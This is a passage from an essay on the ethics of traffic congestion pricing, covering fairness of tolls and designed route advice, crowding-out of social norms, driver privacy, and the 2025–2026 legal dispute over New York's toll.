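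Fair odds don't account for urgency, however, so the 69-minute trip may go to somebody with an interview. Unlike Ana under the toll, she can ignore the advice without paying and take the slow road, which always takes an hour.

The definition also compares only drivers who make the same journey, so a policy can satisfy it and still favour one suburb over another. It also leaves out people who aren't driving. With no information, half of the traffic uses the slow road every day. With the best advice, 60% uses it on average and 85% on incident days. Families who live along that road get more noise and fumes, and nobody has sent them a message or asked them to agree. A half-hour toll on the fast road with full information would be worse for them, because it sends 75% of the traffic past their homes on average.

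### Buying permission

Some people would object to a toll even if everyone had the same income. The political philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that putting a price on something can change its meaning for the worse. He distinguishes a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is just a price. If people start to treat a fine as a fee, they feel entitled to do what they used to feel they shouldn't. Similarly, a driver who has paid a toll may think she has bought the right to delay everyone else.

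There is good evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) each time they collected a child late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now seemed to regard the extra time as something they could buy.

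Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect with payments in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there, and just over half said yes. When the question included a substantial yearly payment, only about a quarter did. For many residents, the payment seems to have replaced a sense of civic duty but motivated them less strongly.

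A price can only displace a norm that already exists, and few drivers seem to stay off a busy road for the sake of others. A driver on Pigou's narrow road adds a few seconds to each of a thousand trips and never meets the people delayed, whereas a late parent sees the teacher she has kept waiting. In the Swiss experiment by Hintermann and colleagues, telling people about the costs their travel imposed on others had no clear effect on how they travelled, which suggests that any such norm was weak.

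The size of the price also matters. The day-care fine was small enough for parents to ignore, whereas New York's $9 toll was too large for drivers to ignore, and fewer vehicles entered the zone. The Dutch trial of payments for avoiding the rush hour also did no obvious lasting harm. Most drivers returned to their old habits when the payments stopped, while the Israeli parents kept arriving late more often than they had before the fine. These comparisons are loose, but they suggest that crowding out is a minor risk for an ordinary toll.

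The risk that payment weakens a norm could be larger where people do follow one. Letting solo drivers pay to use a carpool lane may weaken the idea that people should share rides. Paying a neighbourhood to accept diverted traffic looks very much like the Swiss case, and residents might be more willing to accept it if the city asked for their help without offering money.

A social norm against selfish driving would work poorly here. Total travel time in Pigou's example is lowest when half of the drivers take the narrow road. If everyone avoided that road because they thought taking it was selfish, total travel time would be as high as if everyone used it. Driving at rush hour delays other people, but it is sometimes worth it and isn't wrong in itself, so a fee suits it better than a fine. Sandel's point is stronger against the idea that a driver who has paid owes other people nothing more,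 and no experiment can settle whether that idea is right.

### Advice that works by withholding

Drivers who reach a toll know what the planner wants them to do and what they will pay if they refuse, so nobody has misled them. Refusing may still be hard in practice, especially for people with only one road to work.

A designed message is less open. On the incident-day roads, about 29% of the times a driver hears "slow", the day is clear and she would arrive 21 minutes sooner by ignoring the message and taking the fast road. The planner knows which days are clear but doesn't tell her. If the planner told drivers, they would all switch to the fast road.

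The planner can keep the state of the road secret while telling drivers the rule she uses to choose her messages. Drivers in the model of Ambrogio and colleagues know this rule exactly, and following the messages is still each driver's best choice, given what she knows. If she ignores the message "slow", she sometimes saves time, but the other 71% of the time she loses nine minutes, which on average cancels out the gain. Patients in a drug trial accept something similar when they agree not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo.

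Drivers also have a reason to agree in advance to a rule that withholds some information, since the average trip would be longer if everybody were fully informed every morning. A driver who had to choose between full and partial information, without knowing what she would hear on any given day, should choose partial information. Most drivers could probably accept this reasoning, provided that the rule is public.

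That condition rules out an app that secretly hides the narrow road from half its users, and an app whose routing rule is a trade secret. Because the planner is tempted to break her rule on incident mornings, someone independent would also have to check that the messages still matched it.

Drivers may gain nothing from an app's advice, even when its rule is public and following it is their best choice. Suppose a shop on the fast road pays an app to send customers past its door. The app recommends the fast road to 85% of drivers on clear days and 35% on incident days. Drivers sent to the fast road can expect a trip of an hour, the same as on the slow road, and drivers sent to the slow road would lose about 16 minutes by switching, so nobody gains by ignoring the advice. On average, 60% of the traffic passes the shop instead of half, and the average trip takes an hour, the same as with no information.

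If the shop were on the slow road instead, the messages that brought it the most traffic would also minimise travel time. Drivers couldn't tell from the messages whether the app was meant to benefit them or the shop. A greedy toll collector can exploit drivers too, but they can at least see what he charges. The obedience constraint protects a driver from advice she would do better to ignore, but it doesn't guarantee her any share of the gain.

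### What each method must know about drivers

The methods also differ in how closely the planner has to watch people.

| Method | What the planner must know about a driver |
|---|---|
| Daily toll at the edge of a zone | That her car entered that day |
| Marginal-cost toll on every link | Where her car was, and when |
| Payment for avoiding the rush hour | Her usual trips as well as today's |
| Public sign | Nothing |
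| Private route advice | Where she is starting from and where she is going |
| Karma | Each trip that earns or uses credits, and her balance |

Ostrovsky and Yang give privacy as one reason not to apply marginal-cost tolls literally, since the city would have to track every car in real time. Their proposal would track only taxis and delivery vehicles, which the companies that run them already track.

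A city may lose little by choosing the less intrusive toll. In the calibrated models of New York and the San Francisco bridge, the best flat tolls performed nearly as well as the best varying ones. Drivers can also pay a toll anonymously with a prepaid tag, whereas a karma account has to be tied to a particular person, or people would open several.

In theory, a planner needs little data to give private advice. On two roads, she could send messages at random without knowing who received them, and she would never have to check whether anyone obeyed. In practice, people get route advice from phones that record the whole trip, so a driver who worries about the toll camera at 60th Street may already be giving her phone much more information than the camera collects. Cook and colleagues could measure the effect of New York's toll in such detail because Google Maps had anonymised data on so many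 journeys.

### Who may decide

New York's toll has also raised the question of who has the right to impose one. Only 29% of New York residents supported it in a poll in December 2024, a month before it began. Cook and colleagues compare this with Stockholm, where support was 36% before the charge and 66% a year after. Resources' *we need to know more about who benefits from policies that reduce traffic congestion* offers one explanation for the early hostility, which is that the costs are obvious to drivers who pay, while the benefits are diffuse and depend on how the city spends the money. A vote before the launch may therefore reflect fear of the toll more than experience of it. But later approval doesn't show that the people who gave up their trips now support the toll.

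The Biden administration approved the toll in 2024. In February 2025 the Trump administration tried to withdraw that approval and later threatened to withhold highway money if New York didn't switch off the cameras. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the subway and collects the toll, sued.

On 3 March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman, a Trump appointee, ruled that the Trump administration's attempt to end New York's congestion pricing was unlawful. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Federal Judge Rules Trump Can’t Kill Congestion Pricing*, he held that the power to approve a toll does not include the power to end it at will, and that the transportation secretary could end it only under the terms of the agreement with New York.

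Liman also discussed consent, noting that Congress had created the federal programme, an elected state legislature had passed the toll law, and a Senate-confirmed secretary had authorised the agreement. "The democratic process worked," he wrote, according to *Federal judge rules NYC's congestion pricing can continue, ending lengthy legal battle* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026). He left the administration free to appeal and to look for lawful ways of ending the toll. The federal transportation department replied that the toll shut working-class Americans out of roads they had helped pay for, without offering them a free alternative.

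The ruling settles who had authority but leaves open whether the toll is fair. Drivers from New Jersey pay it but elect nobody to the New York legislature, so the federal approval was the only step at which anyone represented them. That is a reason to take the federal role seriously, but it doesn't justify letting one official cancel the agreement at will.

Two suburban New York counties challenged the toll on other grounds, arguing that it discriminates and restricts the constitutional right to travel. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected both claims in July 2026, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports.

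The federal government appealed against Liman's ruling in June, and the case was still before the Second Circuit in November. According to Colon (2026), in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*, the government mainly argues that the dispute concerns a contract and so belonged in a specialised court for claims against the government, and that an agency can always reconsider and revoke an approval. New York's agencies answer that the government can't go back on a cooperative agreement without justification, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*. Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) is dated 24 November but appears to concern Liman's ruling rather than a later one, because it quotes the governor's statement of 3 March word for word.

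Meanwhile, the administration has begun to support similar schemes elsewhere. On 18 November the Federal Highway Administration offered $100 million in grants to fight congestion in cities of more than a million people. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that cities can use the money for measures such as toll lanes and charges to enter a zone. The transportation department didn't explain the change of view.

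Navigation apps have not faced the legal and political scrutiny that tolls have. New York needed a federal programme, a state law and a signed agreement before it could charge drivers $9, and then had to defend the toll in court. A company that changes its routing software can send thousands of cars down a different street the next morning without asking anyone. Residents of that street can't vote on the change as they can on a toll.
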